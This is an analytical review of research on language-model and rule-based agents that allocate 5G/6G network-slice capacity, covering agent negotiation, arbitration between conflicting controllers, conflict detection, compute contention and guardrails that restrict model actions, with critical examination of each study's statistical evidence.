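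None of this comes close to 99.999%. The 5% target, like OnSlicing's budget, is 5,000 times too loose. The traffic model implies roughly 64,000 URLLC packets per run, so if 1 in 100,000 were late, a typical run would contain no late packets. Hussain and colleagues present 5% as a target for scheduling, not for the reliability of the radio link.

### A negotiation between two slices

In another approach, each slice has its own language-model agent, and the agents bargain over capacity. Even a class that sends little traffic then has an agent that can reject an offer, but a class without an agent lacks this protection.

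In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated two agents that shared 40 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of computing capacity. One agent acted for the eMBB slice, which had a delay limit of 50 ms, and the other for the URLLC slice, which had a limit of 10 ms. Each agent used a digital twin, a small simulation of its slice, to predict the delay under a proposed division.

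The agents bargained for up to five rounds. In each round, the language model suggested several shares, the twin tested them, and the agent offered the share that met its limit with the least energy. The other agent could accept or make a counter-offer. An ordinary search program then adjusted an offer if it missed the limit or used more capacity than necessary.

In one published log, eMBB starts with about 22 MHz of bandwidth and 22 GHz of computing capacity, and URLLC starts with about 18 MHz and 18 GHz. URLLC's predicted tail delay is 11.2 ms, which is over its limit. The eMBB agent proposes reducing its own bandwidth to 14 MHz, and the search program cuts eMBB's computing capacity to 4 GHz. The URLLC agent then proposes 23 MHz and 19.5 GHz for itself, which lowers its predicted tail delay to 9.3 ms. Both agents accept in the second round, leaving 3 MHz and 16.5 GHz unused.

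If the agents do not agree within five rounds, the procedure returns the last division, even if it breaks a limit. A small class can therefore lose its guarantee even if its agent refuses every offer.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes, because the search program can raise or lower a share until the forecast fits. A program without a language model might reach similar divisions, but the experiment did not test such a program. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) warns that comparing language-model agents with specialised reinforcement-learned controllers is often a category error. That objection would not apply to a test of the same system without its language model.

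### Neglecting uncertainty

Chergui and colleagues tested two versions of the agents. The first looked only at the mean of the twin's predicted delays, which they call uncertainty neglect. The second used the CVaR of the worst 0.001%. It also tightened its limit when the predictions varied widely, by multiplying the limit by a confidence score:

1 − (standard deviation of predicted delay) / (mean predicted delay).

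With a score of 0.8, for example, a 10 ms limit becomes 8 ms.

In 20 negotiations, the mean-based agents broke the URLLC limit five times and the eMBB limit once, while the CVaR-based agents broke neither. The CVaR-based agents kept more capacity in reserve, so their median energy saving was about 17%, compared with 27% for the mean-based agents.

The difference in URLLC violations is probably real. If both versions had the same failure rate, all five violations would come from the same version in only about 5% of such experiments. However, the difference may be due more to the size of the safety margin than to the use of CVaR. The mean-based agents treated a delay below 70% of the limit as wasteful, so the URLLC agent aimed for a mean between 7 and 10 ms. At 9.9 ms, a small drop in signal quality is enough to breach the limit. A mean-based agent that aimed for 5 ms might also have avoided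 violations.

Another weakness is that the confidence score measures how much the simulated delays vary, not whether the simulation is accurate. A twin built without data from traffic surges could predict nearly identical delays every time and receive a high score. The score also seems to go unused in the log. In one entry, URLLC's agent selects an offer with a tail delay of 9.82 ms and a confidence of 0.94. The formula gives a limit of 9.4 ms, but in the log the delay is compared with 10 ms and accepted.

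Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues repeated the comparison in *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (September 2026), with different capacities and a URLLC slice for connected vehicles. This time, URLLC's reported 99.999th-percentile delay was about 10 ms with either method. CVaR mainly helped eMBB, whose tail delay fell from about 77 to 49 ms. With CVaR, the median energy saving also rose from roughly 3.5% to 5.5%, whereas it had fallen in the 2025 experiment. They do not report how many violations occurred or explain why the effect on energy saving reversed, but it seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

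### Anchoring on the first offer

Negotiators often stay close to the first number mentioned, an effect known as anchoring. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in language-model agents. An agent that starts with a large request for its slice, as a precaution, tends to keep more capacity than it needs. The excess wasted energy in this experiment, but in a full cell it could take capacity from another class.

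Their remedy is to choose the first offer at random. The agent's twin estimates how much bandwidth and computing the slice needs, and the system draws the offer from a range around that estimate. For URLLC, the offer ranges from 85% to 110% of the estimate and is most often about 98%. For eMBB, it can be as low as 60%. Later rounds can raise an offer that is too low.

Low opening requests also have a strategic purpose, since they leave room to negotiate. If the first requests together exceed the cell's capacity, the rules make both agents cut their requests at once, which may push a slice over its delay limit. Chergui and colleagues found the worst results in such cases.

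The test used a language model with a billion parameters and ran 200 negotiations over 60 MHz and 40 GHz. Randomised first offers raised energy savings to as much as 25%, but they increased mean delay because the agents gave up spare capacity. Chergui and colleagues report that both the fixed and the randomised strategy kept URLLC's 99.999th-percentile delay below 10 ms.

### Can these simulations support 99.999%?

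After each of the 200 negotiations, the simulator ran the agreed division for ten steps of 10 ms, for a total of 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time. The next table shows what different numbers of independent observations can establish about a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Independent observations | Chance of seeing at least one failure at 1 in 100,000 | Highest plausible failure rate if none occurs (95% confidence) |
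|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.15% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001% |

Even if all 2,000 steps were independent and none broke the limit, the true failure rate could be 150 times the permitted rate. The evidence is weaker than that because each group of ten steps shares one agreement and one stretch of traffic. The 2025 experiment had only 20 negotiations, and each apparently supplied one delay figure averaged over time, so its "99.999th percentile" is in effect the largest of 20 averages.

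The agents' own forecasts have the same problem. In the September 2026 experiment, each forecast used 100 random draws. The worst 0.001% of 100 draws is a thousandth of one draw, so a CVaR calculated from them is just the largest value. In the 2025 experiment, the radio's efficiency always stayed between 5 and 7 bits per second per hertz, so the simulator could not produce a deep fade, however long it ran.

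The June 2026 agents avoided random draws by assuming that delays follow an exponential distribution. Under this assumption, the CVaR of the worst fraction α is

mean delay × (1 − ln α).

For the worst 0.001%, this is 12.5 times the mean. The URLLC agent's 10 ms limit on CVaR is therefore equivalent to a 0.8 ms limit on the mean, and it gives the agent no information about the tail beyond the mean itself. For the 100 packets at the start of this section, the formula gives a CVaR of 12.6 ms for the worst 5%, half the true value of 25.2 ms. The test traffic included regular bursts, which can also make real delays differ from the assumed distribution.

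More simulation would take little extra compute, because the language models are not needed once the agents agree. Running each of the 200 agreements for 50,000 steps instead of ten would give 10 million steps. Even these would test only the traffic and fading that the simulator's designers thought to include.

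## Controllers that starve a slice between them: the AURA experiment

The bargaining agents of Chergui and colleagues exchanged offers before they changed anything, but a control program in an open radio network may have no way to detect that another is changing the same resources. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, September 2026) reports on two such programs. One enlarges a slice's quota of PRBs to protect its delay target, and the other shrinks the cell's total budget to save energy. The researchers then placed an arbiter, AURA, between these programs and the base station.

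Both agents followed fixed rules rather than learned policies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang chose simple rules so that they could attribute any trouble to the combination of agents and not to a badly trained policy. The experiment is therefore evidence about learned controllers only to the extent that they would react similarly to the same measurements.

### Two agents and one budget

The base station, the core network and two phones ran as software on one server, with a simulated radio link between them. The cell had 51 PRBs. Slice 1 had a one-way delay target of at most 18 ms, and slice 2 had a throughput target of at least 8 Mb/s.

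Each slice has a quota, the most PRBs it can receive in a time slot, and a cap limits the total. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them all down by the same proportion. Each run began with quotas of 22 PRBs for slice 1 and 18 for slice 2, under a cap of 48.

The agents act every 5 seconds, in steps of 2 PRBs:

- The **delay agent** raises slice 1's quota when delay exceeds 18 ms. It also raises slice 2's quota when throughput falls below 8 Mb/s, and lets the quotas drift back when both slices are comfortably within target.
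- The **energy agent** lowers the cap when the slices use less than 72% of it, and raises the cap when they use more than 92%.

These rules can work against each other. A larger quota for slice 1 leaves more capacity idle, so the energy agent cuts the cap. The base station then scales the quotas down, delay rises, and the delay agent requests a larger quota.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran each of four arrangements five times, for six minutes per run. Each phone was sent 15 Mb/s, and slice 1's traffic rose twice to 22 Mb/s for 90 seconds. Neither slice was a minority class. The table's last two columns show how far slice 1's quota and the cap moved after the first 40 seconds.

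| Arrangement | Slice 1 over 18 ms | Slice 2 under 8 Mb/s | Quota movement (PRBs) | Cap movement (PRBs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | 82.8% of windows | 0.6% of windows | 0 | 0 |
| Delay agent alone | 81.7% | 55.0% | 19.0 | 0 |
| Both agents | 84.5% | 40.2% | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Both agents with AURA | 92.9% | 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

### The delay agent did the most damage alone

Slice 2 missed its target most often when the delay agent controlled the cell alone, failing in 55.0% of windows. Adding the energy agent reduced this to 40.2%, so conflict between the two agents cannot be the main cause of the starvation.

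The delay target is a more likely cause. With fixed quotas, slice 1 was late in 82.8% of windows, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute to noisy delays in the simulated radio. The delay agent changed slice 1's quota substantially but lowered that figure by only about one percentage point. Slice 1 probably had enough capacity from the start, since the team's calibration tests imply that 22 PRBs carry about 29 Mb/s, and its traffic peaked at 22 Mb/s.

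These figures may mean that the delay agent kept requesting capacity because no amount would bring the delay within 18 ms, but the experiment did not test this directly. A multiplier on an infeasible guarantee rises for the same reason. If this explanation is right, a realistic delay target might have prevented most of the harm without an arbiter.

It is less clear how slice 2 lost its throughput. With the delay agent alone, slice 1's quota moved by an average of 26 PRBs over the whole run. If it rose from 22 to 48 and slice 2's quota stayed at 18, scaling would leave slice 2 with 13 of the 48 PRBs. That should have been enough for its full 15 Mb/s, since a quota of 13 PRBs carried 19.1 Mb/s in a calibration test with two phones.

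Uneven quotas may have starved slice 2 through the server's processors as well as through a shortage of PRBs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found that such quotas could sometimes cut off one phone because the simulated devices compete for the same processors, and they chose traffic loads meant to avoid this. The base station's eight processor cores averaged about 10% busy during the experiment, but one thread could still have reached the 64–71% that the team had measured in individual threads when a phone lost service. A thread at 70% adds less than 9 percentage points to an average over eight cores.

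### Did the two agents oscillate?

The interaction between the agents explains the movement of the cap better than it explains the starvation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimate that about 7 seconds pass before an agent's measurements reflect its last action. Each agent acts every 5 seconds, so it acts again before it can measure the effect of its previous step. If each agent also amplifies the other's changes, their argument implies a permanent swing of at least 4 PRBs, which is the 2-PRB step times the two control periods that the delay spans.

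The evidence for a permanent swing is weak. During the second rise and fall in traffic, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 PRBs in the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted 4 PRBs, and a movement of 2 PRBs can be a single step.

The experiment also lacks a run with the energy agent alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that neither agent produces the swings by itself, but the cap stayed fixed when the delay agent ran alone only because that agent has no rule for changing it. By the calibration figures, two phones receiving 15 Mb/s each need about 23 PRBs, or 48% of the starting cap. The energy agent on its own would cut the cap to about 32 PRBs before usage reached 72% of the cap. That drop of 16 PRBs is not far from the average cap movement of 18.8 PRBs over the whole run with both agents active.

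### The arbiter's three checks

With AURA in place, an agent can only propose a change. The arbiter carries it out if it passes three checks:

1. **Feasible total.** After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 PRBs, and slice 1's quota must not be below a set floor.
2. **Waiting time.** At least 8 seconds must have passed since the last change to the same quota or cap.
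3. **Minimum change.** The proposal must change something by at least 1 PRB.

When proposals conflict, those that restore an SLA come first, then those that raise throughput, then those that save energy. An agent whose proposal fails receives the reason.

The feasible-total check probably does most to protect slice 2. While the quotas fit under the cap, the base station does not need to scale them down, so a larger quota for slice 1 takes nothing from slice 2. But the check has a floor only for slice 1. Slice 2 kept its 18 PRBs because neither agent tried to reduce them. An energy agent allowed to cut quotas could have starved slice 2 with AURA's approval.

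Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also argue that the arbitrated cell must settle if the waiting time is longer than the loop delay. Every accepted change then rests on measurements that already include the effects of earlier changes to the same quota or cap, so it improves the most important unmet objective without harming a more important one. Since there are only finitely many combinations of quotas and cap, the changes must eventually stop.

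The argument, which the paper gives only in outline, holds only under several conditions. The waiting time must exceed the delay. It is set to 8 seconds against an estimated delay of 7, and the team's software will not start an arbitrated run without such a margin. The minimum change must be no larger than an agent's step, or the arbiter would reject every proposed change. Traffic must also stay steady for long enough, because a new load can create a new unmet objective. The settled state is feasible only in the sense that the quotas fit under the cap, so both slices could still be missing their targets.

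### Why 98% of rejections came from one check

At the start of a run, the quotas total 40 PRBs and the cap is 48, leaving a gap of 8. Each step by the delay agent raises a quota by 2, and each cut by the energy agent lowers the cap by 2, so four accepted requests close the gap. The cell typically settled with quotas of 26 and 18 under a cap of 44. Either agent's next request then fails the first check, because raising slice 1's quota would bring the total to 46, above the cap, and lowering the cap to 42 would put it below the total.

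In the five arbitrated runs, AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 because of the feasible-total check and 11 because of the waiting time. The minimum change caused no rejections, since the agents always moved in steps of 2 PRBs.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute most of these rejections to the energy agent's attempts to shrink the cap. But an agent that makes one proposal every 5 seconds can make at most 360 in five six-minute runs, so at least 177 of the 537 rejections must have come from the delay agent.

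AURA therefore stabilised the cell by leaving both agents able to do almost nothing. Slice 2 did about as well as with fixed quotas, and the cap was 4 PRBs lower. Slice 1 did worse, with 92.9% of windows late, although its quota was larger than at the start. When the team fixed the quotas at AURA's settled values and removed the agents, 87.0% of windows were late. The remaining difference of about six points is unexplained and, with five runs, could be partly chance.

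Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a higher cap together. This would break the deadlock, but it would probably not help slice 1 much on this platform, where the delay agent gained little from extra capacity.

### An arbiter that includes the guarantees

AURA checks whether quotas fit, but not whether they deliver what the operator promised. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an arbiter that checks both. The arbiter collects the targets of all the xApps and computes one joint allocation. It treats physical limits and the operator's rules, including a minimum rate for every protected user, as hard constraints, but it can relax the xApps' own targets, starting with the least important.

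The simulations had four cells and 20 users, three of whom were guaranteed 2 Mb/s. The team corrupted the xApps' requests to imitate the mistakes of language models. xTRUCE never let a protected user fall below the guaranteed rate. When the most demanding requests were turned directly into allocations, at least one protected user fell below it in 30–86% of intervals, depending on the amount of corruption.

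Scaling those allocations down to fit the physical limits was even worse, at 65–92%. AURA's base station uses similar scaling when quotas exceed the cap, which can take capacity that a guarantee needs, as PSASlicing's proportional cuts can.

xTRUCE's protection assumes that some allocation meets all the guaranteed rates, and the team left out simulated networks where none did. It also covers only the users on the operator's list. When the xApps requested 24 Mb/s for each of the other users, the shortfall reached 21.7 Mb/s. Those users had no guarantee, so this is displacement, not starvation.

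### Commands that the base station ignored

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang had to repair their base station before they could run the experiment. They used OpenAirInterface, open-source 5G software that is common in research, with FlexRIC, a platform for xApps. They found that the slice interface in the standard version returned random numbers as measurements. It also acknowledged commands to change a slice's share, but the scheduler never received them. The feature table in EURECOM's *FlexRIC* is consistent with this, since it lists slice control as available for an emulated base station but not for OpenAirInterface's 5G base station.

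The team wrote and tested its own enforcement code. Raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 PRBs increased its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 Mb/s.

A study that relies on the standard interface and counts acknowledgements as success could end up comparing controllers that have no effect on the radio. It might credit a controller with protecting a small class that the ordinary scheduler protected, or attribute starvation to a controller that could not have caused it. Researchers can rule this out by showing that a slice's measured throughput changes with its quota, as the ORANSlice paper does for its own slicing software.

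The problem is relevant to xTRUCE's over-the-air test, which sent allocations to an OpenAirInterface base station through FlexRIC's slice service. The test mainly checked whether the allocations satisfied the limits, apparently using a data rate per PRB that the team had measured in advance. The result would therefore have been much the same if the base station had ignored every command. Xia and colleagues may have used a modified version of the software, but they describe no separate check that throughput followed the quotas.

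Enforcement can also be partial. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran a slicing xApp with five real phones on a base station whose software descends from a different open-source project. Each slice's share was supposed to be a strict maximum, but in two periods of the test, slices exceeded it in 13% and 39% of measurements, based on the team's estimates from throughput. The setting evidently worked as a weight rather than a strict limit, so a controller that lowers a large slice's maximum to protect a small one may free less capacity than intended.

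### Detecting conflicts between xApps

Operators could also look for conflicts before they install a program. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, use three categories from the O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the open-network specifications:

- In a **direct** conflict, two programs set the same parameter.
- In an **indirect** conflict, they set different parameters that affect each other or the same performance measure, and engineers can observe the link.
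- An **implicit** conflict is similar, but the link is not observable.

AURA's agents have an indirect conflict, because one sets a quota and the other sets the cap that can shrink it.

PACIFISTA runs each program alone in a test environment and records the distributions of its decisions and the resulting performance. It then compares the distributions of two programs and gives the pair a severity score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a maximum score, and PACIFISTA installs programs in order of priority, leaving out any that would exceed it.

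The team tested this on the Colosseum emulator. When a throughput xApp and an energy xApp ran together, broadband got about half the rate it got with the throughput xApp alone, and the pair used more PRBs than the energy xApp alone, so neither achieved its purpose. In another test, five simple xApps drew random allocations around different averages. With a tolerance of 0.25, one of them could run only with the xApp most similar to it, and that pairing was associated with a 16% loss of broadband throughput. The same tolerance excluded an xApp associated with a loss of about 32%.

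The score measures how much two programs differ but doesn't show which class suffers. The xApp associated with the 16% loss also gave URLLC 51% more PRBs and shortened URLLC's queue by 84%. An operator who looked only at the broadband score would see a conflict even though URLLC gained. PACIFISTA can apply a separate threshold to each measure in each slice, but the published scores omit mMTC because its results reportedly resemble URLLC's.

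Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object that testing programs one at a time cannot predict conflicts between agents whose behaviour changes while they run. Their results partly undercut this, because the delay agent starved slice 2 even when it ran alone. Testing that agent by itself would have exposed the problem, provided that someone compared each slice with its own target.

How often each program acts can decide which one prevails. In a follow-up, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, assume that the most recent command is in force, so each program's influence is proportional to how often it acts. If an energy xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10, the energy xApp gets five-sixths of the weight. Predictions based on testing each xApp alone came close to the throughput measured when the two ran together, but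 they were less accurate for PRBs, especially when the energy xApp acted more often. The team warns that accuracy may fall when programs react strongly to each other's effects, the situation AURA's agents were meant to create.

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) argues that methods applied before installation are only as reliable as the profiles, learned graphs and resource estimates behind them. Run-time detectors depend less on these inputs, but a count of conflicts is a poor measure of service. On the five-phone testbed, Sinha and colleagues ran a second xApp that reserved 40% of the cell for one phone in each of three slices. The reservations totalled 120% of the cell, and each exceeded its slice's share, which was at most 39%. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 reservations above a slice's share and 49 cases of overcommitment.

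These counts follow from the design, because every activation broke the limit in all three slices and the limit on the total, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The detector also logged 11 episodes in which a slice's share kept changing, but Sinha and colleagues caution that variable traffic could have caused them. They did not measure whether any phone lost throughput or had delays, so the experiment shows that the controllers issued incompatible commands but does not show that a slice was starved.

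### Agents that compete with the radio for processing

A control program can also harm a class without changing its PRBs. Operators are considering running language models on the base station's processors to share equipment and speed up decisions. *Control-Compute Governance in Agentic AI-RAN* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how this affects the radio. On an over-the-air testbed, a graphics processor decoded signals from a 5G device while a language model with 7 billion parameters worked continuously on network-control tasks.

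The median time to decode one block of data was normally about 0.175 ms. Loading the model into memory did not change this, but when the model was generating answers, the median rose to about 1.4 ms, eight times as long. A time slot on this network lasts 0.5 ms. Without the model running, 99.9% of blocks were decoded in less than that time, compared with 6.9% when the model ran continuously.

The extra 1.2 ms would hardly matter for web browsing, but for high-voltage electricity distribution it would use up about 40% of the 3 ms that the standard leaves for the radio side. That class could miss its guarantee even with its full share of PRBs. The team measured decoding time with one device sending 1 Mb/s, but did not measure delay or packet loss for separate classes.

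An agent's decisions can also change the load on the processor. If it selects a faster coding scheme, for instance, each time slot may contain more blocks to decode, which leaves less computing capacity for the agent's next decision. Xia and colleagues propose limiting the agent's model to a share of the processor that lets decoding finish on time, and reducing that share before a new setting increases the load.

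These rules were tested only in a simulation based on the testbed measurements. Decoding exceeded its 2 ms budget in less than 0.9% of active slots, compared with up to 20.7% when the model ran without limits. A slot that met the budget could still use two-thirds of the radio side's 3 ms for electricity distribution. The agent took between 3.1 and 12.6 seconds to reach and apply a decision, while a fixed share sized for the heaviest load took 13.2 seconds.

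## Language-model controllers restricted to vetted actions

A language model that controls a network can propose a harmful setting, so several research groups limit what the model may do. In their designs, ordinary code lists the permitted actions, checks the model's output before it reaches the network, or does both. Safety layers restrict reinforcement-learned controllers in a similar way. Language models add a further risk because they may also have to infer the guarantee from an operator's written request.

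### Choosing a rate limit from a list

In *Agentic Orchestration for SLA-Constrained Network Slicing in Programmable Mobile Data Planes*, Moreira, Moreira and colleagues (2026) gave the model very little freedom. Their controller adjusts maximum bit rates in the user plane function, the core-network software that forwards traffic between the radio network and external networks. They ran real forwarding software with artificial traffic on a two-site testbed. Two Gold slices started with limits of 200 Mb/s each, two Silver slices with 150 Mb/s each and one Bronze slice with 100 Mb/s, totaling 800 Mb/s.

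After each 10-second window of traffic, the controller takes four steps:

1. Code lists the permitted sets of limits. Gold's limits never change. While another class is overloaded, its limit may stay the same or fall, but not rise. Once the overload ends, the only option is to restore the initial limits.
2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the traffic measurements and names one option on the list.
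3. Code checks that the option is on the list and obeys the rules. If it fails, the controller keeps the current limits, which counts as a fallback.
4. Code sends any change to the user plane function.

The model never writes a rate itself, and its stated reasons have no effect. Each run went through normal traffic, a Bronze overload, a Silver overload and a recovery. The controller got the identity of the overloaded class from the test schedule, so the experiment does not show whether it could have identified the class on its own.

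The team compared this restricted agent with a freer agent and three fixed policies, running each ten times. The table lists the limits for each Gold, Silver and Bronze slice, then the total throughput, all in Mb/s.

| Controller | Limits, Bronze overload | Limits, Silver overload | Total, Bronze overload | Total, Silver overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 200, 150, 100 | 200, 150, 100 | 562.14 | 650.21 |
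| Threshold | 200, 150, 50 | 200, 120, 50 | 507.73 | 574.58 |
| Greedy | 180, 140, 160 | 170, 180, 100 | 562.14 | 650.22 |
| Freer agent | Gold at 200, others vary | Gold at 200, others vary | 531.47 | 585.69 |
| Restricted agent | Gold at 200, others vary | Gold at 200, others vary | 534.41 | 578.69 |

The greedy policy raises the overloaded class's limit by lowering the others. In the Silver overload, it cut each Gold slice's limit from 200 to 170 Mb/s, and total throughput was only 0.01 Mb/s higher than with static limits. Perhaps Gold was sending less than 170 Mb/s, so the cut did no harm, and Silver had little extra traffic to send. A separate limit on each session, which the controllers did not change, could also have kept Silver from sending more. Or Gold may have lost traffic while Silver gained it, though the loss and gain would have had to be almost equal. Total throughput cannot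 show which of these happened, just as it could not show whether CLARA's voice slice was starved.

The restricted agent carried 28 Mb/s less traffic than static limits did in the Bronze overload and 72 Mb/s less in the Silver overload. Moreira and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute this loss to better protection for any class. The network carried 650 Mb/s in the Silver overload, so it probably had spare capacity at 562 Mb/s in the Bronze overload, and cutting Bronze may not have helped any other class. If Bronze had held a guaranteed rate close to 100 Mb/s, such a cut would have starved it. The agent's rules do not prevent this, because they set no minimum for Silver or Bronze.

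### Zeros that follow from the rules

The freer agent could raise limits during an overload, and its model had to declare an action as well as choose an option. In 240 windows, it changed the limits 124 times. It oscillated 80 times, moving to a new set of limits and then immediately returning to the previous set. It also fell back 50 times, mostly during recovery, when the declared action contradicted the chosen option. The restricted agent made 32 changes, with no oscillations or fallbacks.

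The rules account for much of this improvement. If the list contains no increases, no selector can lower a limit and then restore it during an overload, so a program that picked options at random would not have oscillated there either. Similarly, the model cannot contradict itself about the action when code derives it from the chosen option.

Moreira and colleagues would have needed to test a non-learned selector with the same list, measurements and timing to show what the language model adds. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work. *ORION* (2026), a study of where to place slices, includes a similar test that keeps the selection step fixed and varies only the plans, so any difference in the number of slices admitted must come from the plans. The equivalent test in the rate-limit experiment would keep the list fixed and vary only the selector.

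Gold's limits stayed the same in all 480 windows with the two agents, but these limits only cap Gold's rate and do not guarantee it any bandwidth. The team did not measure throughput, loss or delay for each class, so Gold could have lost half its packets even though its limits never changed.

The restricted agent is also slow. The model typically produced a response in 2.7 seconds, but the median interval between decisions was 44 seconds, partly because the controller measures, decides and acts in sequence. The agent therefore cannot respond to a surge that begins and ends between two decisions.

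### Checking before and after each change

The rate-limit code checks whether an option is on the list, but not what effect it will have. Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili (2026), in *SlicePlanner*, add a forecast before each change and a measurement after it. A prediction model ranks the possible values of one setting, such as a slice's share of PRBs, by their expected effect on throughput and delay. A language model, Llama-3.1, then selects from the ranking. The change goes ahead only if it passes two tests:

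- Even on a cautious forecast, every slice must keep its minimum rate and stay within its maximum delay.
- The change must not contradict any of the rules that the system has extracted from past measurements, such as a limit on the cell's total throughput. A logic program searches for contradictions.

After the change, the system waits and measures again. It keeps the new value if a combined score for throughput and delay has improved and every slice meets its SLA. If the score has not improved or another slice has got worse, it restores the old value. It rebuilds the extracted rules when recent measurements contradict them too often, which in the simulations meant in at least 30% of the last ten intervals.

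The first test could block useful changes during a shortage. Suppose telemetry is getting half its guaranteed rate and no setting can deliver the full rate. A change that would raise telemetry to 90% of that rate fails the test, because telemetry would still miss its minimum. SlicePlanner then keeps the existing configuration, records the problem and, if the problem persists, tries other settings under controlled conditions.

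The simulated cell had ten eMBB users, ten URLLC users and six mMTC users, and demand rose to 2.5 times its normal level for a tenth of each run. The table shows how often two of the slices exceeded their delay limits.

| Controller | eMBB violations | URLLC violations | Total throughput (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static shares | 38.2% | 41.5% | 47.1 |
| Threshold rule | 22.4% | 28.7% | 48.9 |
| Highest predicted gain, no checks | 16.8% | 19.3% | 51.3 |
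| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% | 52.7 |
| SlicePlanner without extracted rules | 9.3% | 12.0% | 52.8 |
| SlicePlanner without the check afterwards | 8.9% | 11.2% | 53.1 |
| Full SlicePlanner | 5.2% | 6.8% | 53.6 |

The extracted rules and the later check each reduced violations by about 40% without lowering total throughput. The mMTC slice exceeded its limit only 0.3% of the time with the full system. But none of these variants kept the checks and removed the language model, so the model's contribution is unknown. The simulated controller also adjusted transmission power and carrier bandwidth, which affect the whole cell, so the results are little evidence of what the checks do when one slice can gain only at another's expense.

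The over-the-air test is closer to that situation. It used two commercial 5G devices, each in its own slice, and an OpenAirInterface base station. When a device lost more than 1.5% of its packets, the controller could raise that device's share of the capacity and reduce the other's. SlicePlanner had lower 95th-percentile packet loss and delay variation at every load than a language model without checks and two methods based on past data. Its results were worse without the check.

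Al-Chaab and colleagues report these results mostly as charts. Their abstract gives reductions in delay violations of up to 86% against static slicing and 50% against reinforcement learning. It mentions the over-the-air test alongside these figures, but the figures match the simulated eMBB results in the table.

Rollback also takes time. In the over-the-air test, SlicePlanner waited ten seconds before judging a change, so a harmful change could break a rate guarantee in five successive two-second windows. The paper reports that the base station acknowledged commands in under a millisecond, but the AURA team found that the standard version of the same software acknowledged commands that never reached the scheduler. Still, the differences in packet loss between the controllers suggest that at least some of SlicePlanner's commands took effect.

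### Turning a written request into a constraint

These two controllers start with limits and SLAs already entered as numbers, whereas the system in *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) starts with a written request. The paper comes from the equipment maker Ericsson. One example request is to maximise cell throughput, serve mobile broadband on a best-effort basis and guarantee 99.99% reliability for ultra-reliable traffic.

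A language model with 7 billion parameters, the interpreter, converts the request into a template with one objective and a list of constraints. Each constraint names a service, a quantity, a threshold and whether the threshold is a minimum or a maximum. It also states how to average the measurements and whether the limit applies to each user or to the whole cell. A second program, the optimiser, turns the template into a mathematical problem:

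maximise *T*(broadband) + *T*(reliable), subject to *R*(reliable) ≥ 0.9999,

where *T* is throughput and *R* is reliability. The optimiser cannot solve this directly, because nobody has a formula for how *T* and *R* depend on the network's settings. It tries different values of a weight for each service, about once a second, and learns from the results. A reinforcement-learned controller uses the weights to decide how cautiously to code each transmission. A weight near 0 gives slow but reliable transmissions, while higher weights favour speed.

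In a two-minute simulation, the optimiser settled on a weight of about 0 for the reliable service and 0.45 for broadband. Reliability exceeded 99.99% for 94% of the run, and the few lost packets came during deep fades.

If the interpreter left out the reliability clause, the optimiser would maximise total throughput. In the paper's tests with a single service, throughput peaked at a weight of about 0.34, so the optimiser would probably move the reliable service's weight towards that value, causing more transmissions to fail.

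### When the clause about the small class goes missing

Demirel and colleagues tested their interpreter on 1,000 requests, before and after training it for the task. Both versions produced output in a valid format every time.

| Result in 1,000 requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All constraints correct | 215 | 980 |
| Missing-constraint errors | 724 | 4 |
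| Errors in where a constraint applies | 76 | 10 |

A format check would therefore have caught none of the errors. The system also checks that each quantity has a unit and an averaging method, that minimums and maximums are the right way round, and that thresholds are within a plausible range. A template with a missing constraint can pass all these checks because constraints are optional. About 10% of the templates in the training collection had no constraints.

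Applying a constraint to the wrong thing can be as harmful as omitting it. In the two-class cell, suppose the interpreter turns telemetry's 1 Mb/s guarantee into a minimum for the whole cell. Broadband alone carries 50 Mb/s, so the cell meets the constraint while telemetry gets nothing.

The training data may also put small classes at a disadvantage. URLLC and gaming each make up 20–25% of the templates, while mMTC, web and messaging share the roughly 20–30% left after streaming and voice. The published error counts combine all services, so the 98% success rate could hide a higher error rate for mMTC. All the requests were artificial, and operators may phrase theirs less predictably.

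Studies of other translation systems have found similar omissions. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) describes "first-clause capture", in which a model that receives several requirements in one sentence often satisfies only the first. Splitting the sentence into separate requirements, or listing every affected location, fixed the failed cases. The Ericsson example puts total throughput first and the reliability guarantee last, so this error would remove the guarantee.

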